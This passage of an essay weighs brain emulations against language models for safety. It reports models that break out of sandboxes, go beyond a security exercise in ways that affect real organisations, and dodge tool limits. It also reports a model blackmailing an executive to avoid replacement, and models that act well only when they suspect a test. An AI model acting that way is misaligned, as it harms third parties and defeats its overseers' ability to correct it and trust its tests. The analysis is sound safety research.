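She would also come with a record, because the original nurse has already, in the game's terms, played many levels with the coin in different places. She has dealt with patients with and without a supervisor in the room, with grateful people and rude ones, at the end of a double shift, and with strangers who could never repay her. Forty years of this would let us tell apart many goals that a training run leaves mixed up. Nobody was grading most of it, which matters because a system like Hacker-Opus misbehaves only where it finds a grader. People also behave better when others are watching, but few could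 keep up an act in front of their families for decades, and someone whom the makers chose late in life would not have known there was any reason to.

A language model can also build up a track record after its developers stop training it, since millions of people may use it. But developers replace their models often and train each new one to avoid the failures they found in the last. Good results may then mean the new model has better goals, or only that it has learned to avoid the failures its developers check for.

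### Evolution and upbringing

Optimization also shaped human motives. Natural selection acted on the nurse's ancestors, and her parents and teachers spent years rewarding some of her behaviour and punishing some of it.

Langosco and colleagues use evolution to illustrate goal misgeneralization. Selection favoured whatever increased genetic fitness, but people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Food and love were proxies for fitness, goals that usually went together with it and were easier to pursue directly. The researchers reproduced something like this in a game where an agent earned points only by opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, although the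 extra keys were worthless.

Upbringing can be just as ambiguous. A child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to care about other children, or about praise.

Evolution is the best-known example of an optimizing process that produced intelligent minds with goals other than the ones it selected for, and people who worry about trained AI often cite it for that reason. So it would be a mistake to trust emulations on the grounds that evolution reliably produces the goals it selects for. The analogy with AI training is loose, because natural selection acts on genes over many generations, while training adjusts the parameters of the system itself. Still, evolution's example is no reassurance about optimization in general.

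People want an emulation to care about roughly what they care about, not to maximise its number of descendants, and they already have the motives that evolution produced. A nurse who adopts a stranger's baby does nothing for her genetic fitness, yet most people would be glad to have her motives copied. Any divergence between human motives and genetic fitness arose long before the scan, and the copy would preserve it.

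The objection is stronger when the emulation's surroundings change. A taste for sugar served people well until sugar became cheap. The nurse's kindness developed among people who had faces, grew old and existed one at a time. It might depend on seeing a patient in front of her, or it might extend easily to ten thousand names on a list, and we could not tell which from her forty years on the wards. The protection is therefore nearly complete for work like the template's own, but weakens as the work becomes less familiar. A trained system has the same weakness in unfamiliar surroundings, and there is more doubt about which goal it was pursuing in familiar ones.

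### Learning after the copy

People learn partly from reward, repeating what has brought them pleasure, praise or money. An emulated person would keep learning this way in surroundings that the person she was copied from never experienced, and whoever owned the computer she ran on would control most of the rewards.

Her owner could train her without meaning to. Suppose a firm runs 100 copies of an emulated saleswoman for a week, keeps the copy that sells most, and starts the next week with 100 copies of that one. Each week's experience makes a copy slightly more or less willing to mislead customers. Call the standard deviation of that change σ, and suppose that its correlation with the week's sales is only 0.2. The best seller among 100 will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in sales, so the firm's choice raises the willingness to mislead by about

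0.2 × 2.5 × σ = 0.5σ

a week. If the changes last and the correlation stays the same, they add up to 25σ after 50 weeks. Without the selection, ups and downs would mostly cancel out, and a single copy would typically end up about 7σ (√50 × σ) from where she began, in either direction. The numbers are invented, but the firm has given its saleswoman a training objective simply by keeping its best worker.

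Hacker-Opus shows that later rewards can corrupt a system that started well, since the version saved before its training had made no unauthorised attacks. A person might resist better, since programmers who take jobs writing careless code do not usually come to admire Hitler. Adult character appears sturdier than a language model's in at least this respect. But those programmers go home to people who knew them before they took the job, and an emulation might not. She might also change faster. At five times human speed, the sceptical memo's upper limit for early emulations, she would have ten years of experience in two calendar years.

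Research on trained agents offers little help in predicting the outcome. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents from more than 100 different training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It notes that researchers still know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's final behaviour. For an emulation, the early stages would be a human childhood and career and the next would be life as software, a sequence nobody has yet observed.

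Here an emulation compares rather badly with a current language model, whose parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Developers can test one version and know that the same version will be in use next month, even if its behaviour varies with what people ask of it. An emulation would be a slightly different person by then. Her owner could restart her from the same saved state every morning, but then she would never get better at her job. A more practical precaution would be to keep an early copy and regularly compare her with it. The protection is strongest when someone first switches her on, and how long it lasts depends on who controls her rewards and whether they select among her copies.

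### Objectives that return with the modelling

When makers use machine learning to fill gaps in the scan, the harm depends on what the training objective measures. Modellers might adjust the parameters for one type of neuron until its activity matched recordings of real neurons. Several settings could fit those recordings but behave differently in other conditions, just as two goals fitted every training level in CoinRun. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves generally that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. But a model of a single neuron has no goals, so the likely result is an inaccurate neuron. Enough inaccurate neurons could still change the emulation's character, though training them to match recordings would not push the emulation towards pleasing anybody.

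The modellers might instead adjust the whole emulation until her old friends agreed that she was behaving like herself. This would resemble the experiment in which feedback made AI systems more convincing without making them more correct. The emulation might come to seem very familiar to her friends while her motives drifted away from those of the original person. The original's forty years of good conduct would then be poor evidence about the emulation.

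Most of the protection survives if modellers fit an emulation's parameters only to measurements of cells, but very little does if they fit them to judgements of conduct. Fitting to conduct will be tempting, because asking a person's friends to judge her emulation is far cheaper than recording her neurons. Makers could promise to use behavioural tests only to check a finished emulation and never to adjust one. They would find that promise hard to keep when an expensive emulation failed, because the obvious response would be to change something and test it again, and after enough rounds the test would have become a training objective.

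## Whether language models already carry human values

Salamon and Chalmers compared emulations with machines that might value almost anything. That description was fair for systems whose goals came from a programmer or a game's score, but it fits language models less well because developers train them on human writing.

A language model first learns to predict text, much of which is about what people want. To guess the next line of a quarrel between two sisters over their mother's house, it has to keep track of what each sister thinks she is owed and what she would take as an insult. It learns to do this from the text, without programmers writing any of it down.

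When a language model is trained to predict text, its score rises as much for convincingly continuing a swindler's letter as for continuing a kind person's. At this stage it can write as almost anyone and has no settled character of its own. Developers then train it towards a character they have described. According to Anthropic's web page *Alignment*, the company's alignment team tries to work out the ideal "assistant" persona for Claude and to train the model to have it.

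This second stage brings back part of the value specification problem, since someone has to write the description. But the task is easier than it once looked, because the model has already learned the concepts. A developer can ask for honesty, for example, without defining it.

### Knowing, imitating and being moved

Knowledge of human values is not, by itself, evidence of safety. A con man knows what his victims value, often better than their friends do, and this makes him more dangerous. An actor playing a loving father also behaves like one, for as long as the play lasts. A real father is moved by love for his daughter, and that love still determines what he does when she is ill and he would rather be somewhere else.

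In the sense that matters for safety, a system is moved by a value if the value steers what it does, whether or not it feels anything. Such a system gives up other things for the value, finds another way to serve it when the usual way is blocked, and acts the same when nobody is checking. Testers can find out what a system knows about a value by asking questions, and good conduct in ordinary situations shows that it can at least imitate having the value. To find out whether the value steers the system, testers need situations that are unfamiliar, that require giving up something else, or that appear to be unobserved.

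People can also know what is right without acting on it. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, for instance, still knew the rules yet didn't always follow them. But if a person does act on her values, an accurate copy of her should too.

A system that did what a good person would do in every situation, including unobserved ones, would be just as safe as that person. The worry is that an imitation learned from examples will not extend to situations the examples don't cover.

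### How training picks a character

Anthropic's researchers have proposed what they call the persona selection model. In their account, a language model learns to simulate many characters while it is learning to predict text, and later training picks out one of them, the assistant, and refines it. A simplified version is easy to write down. If *c* stands for a character, the chance of a given answer is

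P(answer) = Σ P(c) P(answer | c),

and training on an example *e* changes the weight on each character in proportion to how likely that character was to produce it:

P(c | e) ∝ P(e | c) P(c).

Suppose there are only two characters, one honest and one honest only when watched, and that human writing has given them weights of 4 to 1. Both would tell the truth in most training examples, so ten million of those examples leave the ratio at 4 to 1. An example that the second character would be half as likely as the first to produce doubles the ratio to 8 to 1, and ten such examples raise it to about 4,000 to 1. The numbers are invented, and a real network does not keep a list of characters. But the calculation shows why a few well-chosen examples that would tempt the second character to lie can teach more than a very large number in which both would tell the truth.

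It also shows what human writing contributes when training cannot distinguish between two goals, as in CoinRun. Something else then determines which goal the system learns, and for a language model that is partly the characters in human text. This is better than an arbitrary choice because most of those characters are recognisably human, but some behave well only when watched. The account would also explain why training on insecure code could make a model malicious in general, since careless or hostile people are more likely to write such code.

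Another 2026 paper, *The Assistant Axis* by Christina Lu and colleagues, suggests that models can drift from the character chosen for them. The researchers had three openly available models play 275 roles and used the models' internal activity to measure how far each role was from the usual assistant. Conversations about programming kept the models close to the assistant. Long conversations with distressed users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move them away from it, and they then became more likely to give harmful answers.

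A model's statements about itself are a poor guide to how deep its character goes. The blogger thezvi, in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, warns that such statements depend heavily on the circumstances of the conversation. People who spend a lot of time drawing out a model's personality may mistake "one aspect or mask out of many" for the real one. He thinks Anthropic risks the same mistake when its staff interview a model in what is obviously an assessment.

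An emulation and a language model would both carry human values, but in different ways.

| | Language model | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| What is copied | Patterns in human writing, followed by ratings of the model's answers | The brain mechanisms that produce a person's conduct |
| From whom | Millions of writers, plus the people who describe and rate the assistant | One template |
| What later training changes | The model's character, which developers reshape with each release | Nothing at first, then whatever the emulation learns from her new life |
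| What happens in unfamiliar situations | The model extends patterns from its training, perhaps those of the wrong character | She reacts as the template would have, for better or worse, if the copy is accurate |

### How closely models agree with people

Language models contain a great deal of information about moral opinion. Dillion and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), asked a version of GPT-3.5 to rate 464 moral scenarios that people had already rated. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human averages. Averages hide disagreement between people, and some of the scenarios may have been in the model's training text, but its judgements were still far from alien.

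*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models chose the common good more often than people did. When a moral rule conflicted with better consequences, the models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than people did.

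In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models leaned towards answering "no" whatever the question, so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. People did not lean that way. The researchers compared models with and without chatbot training and concluded that the biases probably came from that training.

Someone who cared about the people in a dilemma would not change sides because of the wording, so the reversals suggest that a habit of refusing produced some of the answers. The models' greater altruism isn't very informative either, because a language model has no money to lose when it recommends generosity. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. The study is still a good example of how a model's answers can resemble a person's while a quite different process produces them.

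Researchers have also trained a model on what people do rather than what they write. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by Marcel Binz and colleagues, describes Centaur, a version of Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B that they fine-tuned on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. More than 60,000 people made over ten million choices in these experiments, many of which involved gambling, memory or learning by trial and error.

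The researchers kept some participants' data out of the training and had Centaur predict their choices. Centaur did better than the original Llama and, in almost every experiment, better than the models psychologists had designed for that kind of task. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added an option.

Centaur shows that a system can learn human patterns of choice from records of behaviour, without any information about people's brains. Few of the experiments had much to do with morality, so Centaur is not evidence that anyone has copied human moral values.

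Critics doubt that Centaur has captured how the mind works. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought and could model any behaviour, including data that no human being produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that comparing outputs alone could make a system that thinks and one that doesn't seem equivalent. It adds that today's neural networks differ from brains in fundamental ways, so Centaur's supporters can't simply appeal to a resemblance between the two.

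These complaints are about explanation, which someone interested only in safety could do without if Centaur's predictions held everywhere. But Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur recalled as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. It had learned how people choose in the experiments it was trained on, without having the limits that help to produce those choices.

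### What developers have found lately

The best evidence on whether models act on the values they express comes from tests in which good conduct gets in the way of finishing a task. Developers now run many such tests. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which looks for bad conduct in simulated situations. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) puts the number of situations at roughly 2,000. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to go beyond the limits it was given or to do things that are hard to undo. Anthropic had also made its alignment testing harder by adding longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents.

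Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in it. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox.

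| Model | Scenarios in which it used something outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is more than twelvefold. Mythos 5.2 is also the more capable model, so greater ability did not make the conduct worse. But remarks that it might be in a test were more common from Mythos 5.2 than from any earlier Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Some of the improvement may be good conduct that appears only under observation, as with the invented character who is honest only when watched.

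Events outside the simulations are a reason to take that possibility seriously. The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a security exercise. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

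Most of what Anthropic has found elsewhere is milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified did very little harm. They look more like the work of an employee too keen to finish the job than the work of an alien mind, although a sensible employee would have known that the form was real.

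Serious cases also seem to be rare. After finding the four break-ins described earlier, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, using a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. The search could have missed some cases, since one Claude model might overlook what another had done, and an earlier, smaller search missed one of the four. Still, a search this large would probably have caught a model that was hostile most of the time.

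Anthropic itself has become slightly less confident in its models' alignment. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited an assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk. By September, the company was less certain because of incidents it had disclosed in cybersecurity tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low".

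Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains the reasoning behind that rating. It distinguishes bad motives that would show up everywhere from those that would appear only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers severe hidden misalignment of the first kind very unlikely. It expects little harm from the second kind, but acknowledges as a limitation of the report that such motives might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

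METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and their conclusions did not change (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

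### Why emulation might add little

If a machine can learn human values from data, the main argument for emulation is much weaker, because developers who train on human text don't have to write most of those values down either. A language model also learns from millions of people, so its character doesn't depend on whether the one person scanned for emulation was as decent as she seemed. Developers can correct a fault in the model and test the new version within weeks.

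This argument requires only that a language model behave well enough across the situations in which people use it, whether or not values move it the way they move a person. The falling escape rates suggest that developers can achieve this where they know what to look for.

However, text records what people say about their values, which isn't quite the same as what motivates them. Novelists and journalists write more about murder and heroic sacrifice than about a man who finds a wallet and hands it in without thinking. His brain contains whatever made him do it, even if he could never explain it. A model trained on text has to infer that disposition from its effects on what people write.

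Training AI on brain activity, which Mineault and colleagues discuss, may be a middle course between language models and emulation. Brain activity is closer than text to the causes of behaviour. One version would train a model to predict brain activity and behaviour together, then give it a virtual body. If this worked, it might capture some unspoken dispositions without a complete brain scan. But the model would still learn patterns from examples, as Centaur did, and it might go wrong in situations that the recordings did not cover.

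### Where the resemblance could fail

A language model that acts as if it has human values in familiar conditions may act differently in unfamiliar ones. Language models have had most of their testing in conversations and tasks similar to those that developers trained them on. The Hugging Face attack and the Claude break-ins happened in more unusual conditions, and the models' good behavior in conversation had given little warning of them.

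In an unfamiliar situation, an accurate emulation would go wrong only where the original person would have, because the same causes would produce the behavior of both. This is an advantage over a system that merely gives similar answers. But the emulation would behave no better than the person would, and nobody may have seen how the person acts in such a situation.

A rough emulation would lose much of the advantage of copying a person's brain, because any part that modellers had trained on her recorded behaviour could, like a language model, reproduce that behaviour without sharing the values behind it. A company that could build only a rough emulation might do better to train a language model, since language models at least have a long record of testing.

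Language models can evidently describe human values, and in ordinary use they imitate a decent person well. It is unsettled whether those values motivate their behavior, and this is becoming harder to find out because the newest models tend to identify situations as possible tests. Emulations have a smaller advantage than Salamon and Chalmers had in mind, because the alternative is no longer a machine that might have any goal at all. An accurate emulation would still give us better reason to expect good motives to last.

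### Deference and self-interest

Developers can also train a language model to have traits that no human has. They can reward it for accepting correction, stopping when an overseer tells it to, and not objecting to being replaced by a newer version. The model also lacks some of the reasons a person would have to object, such as rent to pay or a family to protect.

An emulated nurse would still want to live, love the people in her life and have a sense of what others owed her. She might agree to take orders, as many people loyally do in hospitals and armies, but her own interests could conflict with them. Her makers could remove those interests only by altering her brain, and her forty years of good conduct would then be the record of a different person. The alteration might also make her less kind, if she understood other people's fear of death partly through her own.

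Training does not reliably produce selflessness, however. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models a simulated company job in which each model could read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of trials. That model is several generations old, but the result is a warning about learning from human text. Such text is full of characters who will do almost anything to survive, so a model that picks up human values from it may pick up human self-interest too.

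Deference also makes a system only as good as the person instructing it. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, the model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A nurse with a conscience would refuse to poison a patient no matter who gave the order, and so would an accurate emulation of her. An owner who wanted obedience would then have a reason to emulate someone else.

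## Whether emulations would be easier to predict and inspect

Knowing how an emulation was likely to behave would help people decide whom to emulate and how far to trust the emulation. Salamon thought people would have a fair idea, because they have so much experience with one another. They could also test a saved emulation repeatedly and inspect the computer model while it ran.

### How well people predict one another

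People are not good at spotting lies, despite long practice. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

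The Jury Expert's *Looking for Lying in All the Wrong Places* (2015) reports that police interrogators, customs agents and lawyers do no better at detecting lies, partly because liars fidget and avoid eye contact about as often as honest people do. People also tend to mistake awkwardness for dishonesty. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found a correlation of 0.59 between seeming incompetent and seeming deceptive. Testers might therefore suspect an emulation of lying because a modelling error made her speech slightly halting, and believe another who lied fluently.

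Bond and DePaulo later found that whether people take someone for a liar depends more on how credible that person seems than on who is judging. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that participants believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who didn't. Choosing templates by interview would therefore favour people who seem honest, whether or not they are.

Experiments on lying usually contain equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the effects of this practice. An emulation of a decent person would presumably lie much less than half the time, so a suspicion that she was lying would be less likely to be correct. If she made 10,000 statements and 100 were lies, then at Bond and DePaulo's rates her overseers would suspect 47 of the lies and 3,861 of the truths, and only about 1% of their suspicions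 would be correct.

Personality tests help a little in predicting behaviour. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies that compared people's traits with their behaviour in economic games. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. Across 51 traits, the average correlations with generous or cooperative behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. Even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation between players. *Big five personality traits and performance* gives a similar correlation, 0.20, between conscientiousness and job performance.

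Past behaviour is a better guide, provided the situation stays the same. Thielmann and colleagues cite research in which people's behaviour in a game had a reliability of about 0.70 to 0.80 when they repeated the same game. The correlation between behaviour in two different games was only about 0.40. If this holds outside the laboratory, the emulated nurse's forty years on the wards would be good evidence of how she would behave on a ward, but much weaker evidence of how she would run a bank.

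Averages are easier to predict than single acts. If any two games have a correlation of r, the correlation between a person's average over k games and her average over k different games is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r at 0.4 and k at 10, this comes to 0.87. So an employer who had watched an emulation in many situations could predict fairly well how considerate the emulation would be on average over a year. But a single disastrous act matters more for safety than that average, and people predict single acts badly.

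Researchers have developed more than 400 tools for assessing the risk of violence and other offending. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 such tools, covering 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. Its main measure of the tools' performance was the AUC, which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who later offends than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1.

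The four tools with enough good data on violent offending averaged between 0.64 and 0.72. Tools identified 33% to 80% of the patients who went on to offend violently, in the studies that reported this share. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias.

Eth's plan to screen emulations, or the people they are copied from, looks weaker given these figures but still has some use. Turning away a harmless volunteer does little harm compared with the serious wrong a court does by keeping a harmless patient locked up. Suppose 10 of 1,000 volunteers are dangerous, and a tool catches 80% of them while clearing 85% of the others, the best figures that Ogonah and colleagues found for each. The project would reject about 150 harmless people and accept about 840, along with two dangerous ones. The dangerous share would fall from 1% to about 0.24%. This reduction is useful, but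 a project planning to make a million copies of one volunteer would want a lower risk.

### What copying adds

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Salamon's collaborator Shulman also proposed putting many copies of one saved emulation through psychological tests and staged situations. All the copies would start with the same motives and loyalties, so what testers learned from some would apply to the rest.

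Shulman recognised that copies' values might change as their experiences diverged. He proposed that each copy work for a limited time and then agree to be deleted and replaced by a fresh copy of the tested state. The superorganisms in his title are groups of copies willing to make that sacrifice.

If the software always responded the same way to the same input, a thousand identical test runs would teach the testers no more than one. So they would need to vary the details of the situation, or the random noise in the model's neurons, to make each run a separate sample of how the emulation might behave.

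Suppose an emulated accountant steals from a client in 1 of every 1,000 runs that give her the chance. The probability that she behaves well in n runs is 0.999ⁿ. After 1,000 runs this is still 37%, so testers who stopped there would miss the problem more than a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need so many clean runs that an accountant with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

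0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The same reasoning gives the general limit of 3/n used earlier for temptations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this limit when an operation has no recorded complications. If the accountant steals once during the tests, the testers need about 4,750 runs in total to make the same claim.

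Even then, a rate just below 1 in 1,000 might be too high. If copies of the accountant had a million chances to steal each year, that rate would allow nearly a thousand thefts a year. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million would take about three million runs without a theft.

At the sceptical memo's estimate of $40,000 an hour, 3,000 of those one-hour runs would cost $120 million, and three million would cost $120 billion. By the memo's figures, the hardware for one emulation could instead run at least 1,250 copies of a language model.

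Developers can already rerun language models in this way, and have found a way to avoid some of the counting. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had one model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely other models were to give harmful information in reply to each request. Most of the danger came from the few requests most likely to get a harmful reply.

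To estimate how bad the worst request would be in a much larger set, Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, they expected

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases.

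Testers could try something similar with an emulation by counting how often each staged situation led to a lapse, but they would have to keep running the situations until a rare lapse occurred. A language model, by contrast, calculates a probability for every possible next word, so testers can work out the chance of a particular answer from a single pass through the network, even if the model would give that answer only once in a million attempts. This saves an enormous number of runs, although, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, the chance of one exact answer is an imperfect measure of the chance of a harmful one.

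So copying gives emulations no advantage over language models unless testers can interpret an emulation's behaviour better than a language model's. Bond and DePaulo's results are a reason for caution about assuming they can, since a tester who watched the accountant hesitate over a bribe could easily be wrong about why.

### Situations nobody can stage

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble what happens later. Jones and colleagues state this assumption openly: the test requests and the real ones must come from the same distribution. Suppose instead that testers cannot stage a fraction u of the situations an emulation will face. If she acts dangerously at a rate p in the situations they can stage and q in the others, her overall rate is

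(1 − u)p + uq.

Clean test runs limit how often an emulation could be doing something terrible in situations testers can stage, but not how often it would do so in situations they can't. If one situation in 1,000 is impossible to stage and the emulation would do something terrible in half of those, its overall rate is 1 in 2,000, and three million clean runs would not reveal it.

In some ways an emulation would be easier to fool than a biological person, because the testers' software would control everything she saw and heard. They could show her an unlocked safe in an empty office. They would find it harder to simulate ten years of work with thousands of other emulations, or a technology that nobody had invented. If someone enhanced her, earlier test results would no longer be a reliable guide, for the reason Bostrom gave.

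She might also know about the tests. If she knows that her makers run 3,000 tests for each real assignment, she should put the odds at 3,000 to 1 that any tempting opportunity is a test. Her suspicion would help her makers as long as she could not tell tests from real assignments, because an emulation who was honest only when watched would then behave well on real assignments too. But she might wait for an opportunity that her makers could not have faked.

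Language models present the same problem, and the output of some of the newest already includes remarks that they may be in a test. In situations where nobody can test either system, an accurate emulation has a modest advantage. A correlation of 0.40 between people's behavior in one game and another is weak, but it is evidence that people carry part of their character into new situations. A similar figure for a language model would soon be out of date, because developers replace their models often.

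### Reading every neuron

Shulman's proposal also included "direct observation of their emulation software". The computer would store every variable in the model, so an inspector could look up what each neuron was doing when the accountant promised to return the money. Nobody can do that with a living brain, although developers can do it with a language model.

A researcher could have all the values and still not understand them. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrated this with a chip used in an early home computer and an early games console. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation built from this wiring diagram could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the games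 started up, then analysed the recordings as neuroscientists analyse brains. They could check the answers because engineers already know exactly how the chip works.

One method was to disable the transistors one at a time, much as neurologists study patients with brain injuries. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 others made no difference. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game when disabled. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which one game may need at a point where another does not, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that any of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

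An inspector could make the same mistake with an emulation. If she switched off a group of neurons and the accountant stopped lying, she might think she had found the source of dishonesty, when those neurons actually helped form any complicated sentence.

The other methods produced a mix of true, false and unhelpful findings. A statistical test of how parts of the chip influence each other found some real connections but missed an obvious one. A method that reduces thousands of signals to a few picked out the chip's clock but didn't show what the chip was calculating. Jonas and Kording concluded that, even with complete data, they had fallen well short of a satisfying understanding of the chip.

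They warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains. Their methods were standard, and newer ones might do better. They also think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Inspectors could therefore choose an emulation's tasks carefully, although even a simple task engages many parts of a brain. Still, the chip was easier to study in most respects. It has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a similar variety of proteins at each connection.

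The simulated chip ran its games correctly even though these methods could not reveal how. A brain emulation could likewise work perfectly without its builders understanding it.

The roundworm is a less decisive case, although Jonas and Kording think the chip is more like the worm than like a mouse in scale and specialisation. Neuroscientists have long had the worm's wiring diagram and know that destroying a single neuron can noticeably change its behaviour, but their recordings are incomplete, so more data might still let them reproduce its brain activity. An accurate human emulation would give its inspectors complete data, as Jonas and Kording had for the chip, but for 86 billion neurons instead of 3,510 transistors.

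Inspectors might be able to detect lies without knowing how a brain produces them. They could tell some copies of the accountant to lie and others to tell the truth, then train a program to recognise the difference in their neural activity. Such a detector might easily beat a human judge's 54% accuracy. Researchers already build detectors of this kind for language models.

The chip study suggests that a detector could respond to something that merely accompanies lying. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of them was directly related to it. The match probably came from differences between stages of a game. A detector trained on lies told on orders might respond to the strain of following a strange order. It could then miss a lie that the accountant told calmly for her own benefit.

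### Where the tools are better

Researchers have better tools today for inspecting language models than emulations, mainly because they have working models to practise on. In 2017 Jonas and Kording could still describe the more complex artificial networks as completely opaque. By 2025 researchers at Anthropic were using circuit tracing, which breaks a model's internal activity into parts that respond to recognisable ideas, then follows how those parts influence one another as the model produces an answer. Researchers can check a trace by suppressing one part and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted. This is a better test of what a part does than noticing that it is active when a related idea comes up.

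Some neuroscientists believe that the brain has a "global workspace", which makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. A paper from July 2026 applied this idea to language models. If language models have something similar, inspectors would know where to look first.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can check it for signs of trouble. An emulation would not produce a comparable record, since people do most of their thinking without writing it down. But this advantage of language models may not last. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor.

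These tools are still far from giving a complete account of a model's behaviour. Even with full access to the Claude models that broke into real systems, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for their biased reasoning. A language model is easier to inspect than an emulation would be if one existed tomorrow, but it is still hard to inspect.

Emulations might become easier to inspect later. Human brains share a rough layout, so a method that worked on one emulation would have a reasonable chance of working on another. Researchers often have to adapt their tools when a developer releases a new language model. Neuroscientists could also run experiments on an emulation that are impossible on a patient, such as silencing one neuron for a tenth of a second and then restoring it. Mineault and colleagues suggest that methods for interpreting artificial networks might one day help people understand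 and steer detailed models of whole brains, though they call this speculative.

However, engineers can redesign a language model to make it easier to inspect. For example, they could require its parts to exchange information in a readable form, even if this made the model somewhat less capable. The makers of an emulation could not do that without making it a less faithful copy of the brain.

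## Whether emulations would bring a slower takeoff

People would need time to test emulations and learn how to inspect them. Eth expects emulations to allow more time for this than AI built from scratch would, because the first emulation would think about as well as one person and the brain's tangled structure would make it hard to improve. Bostrom gives another reason, that each emulation would need a lot of computing power, but he doubts the conclusion.

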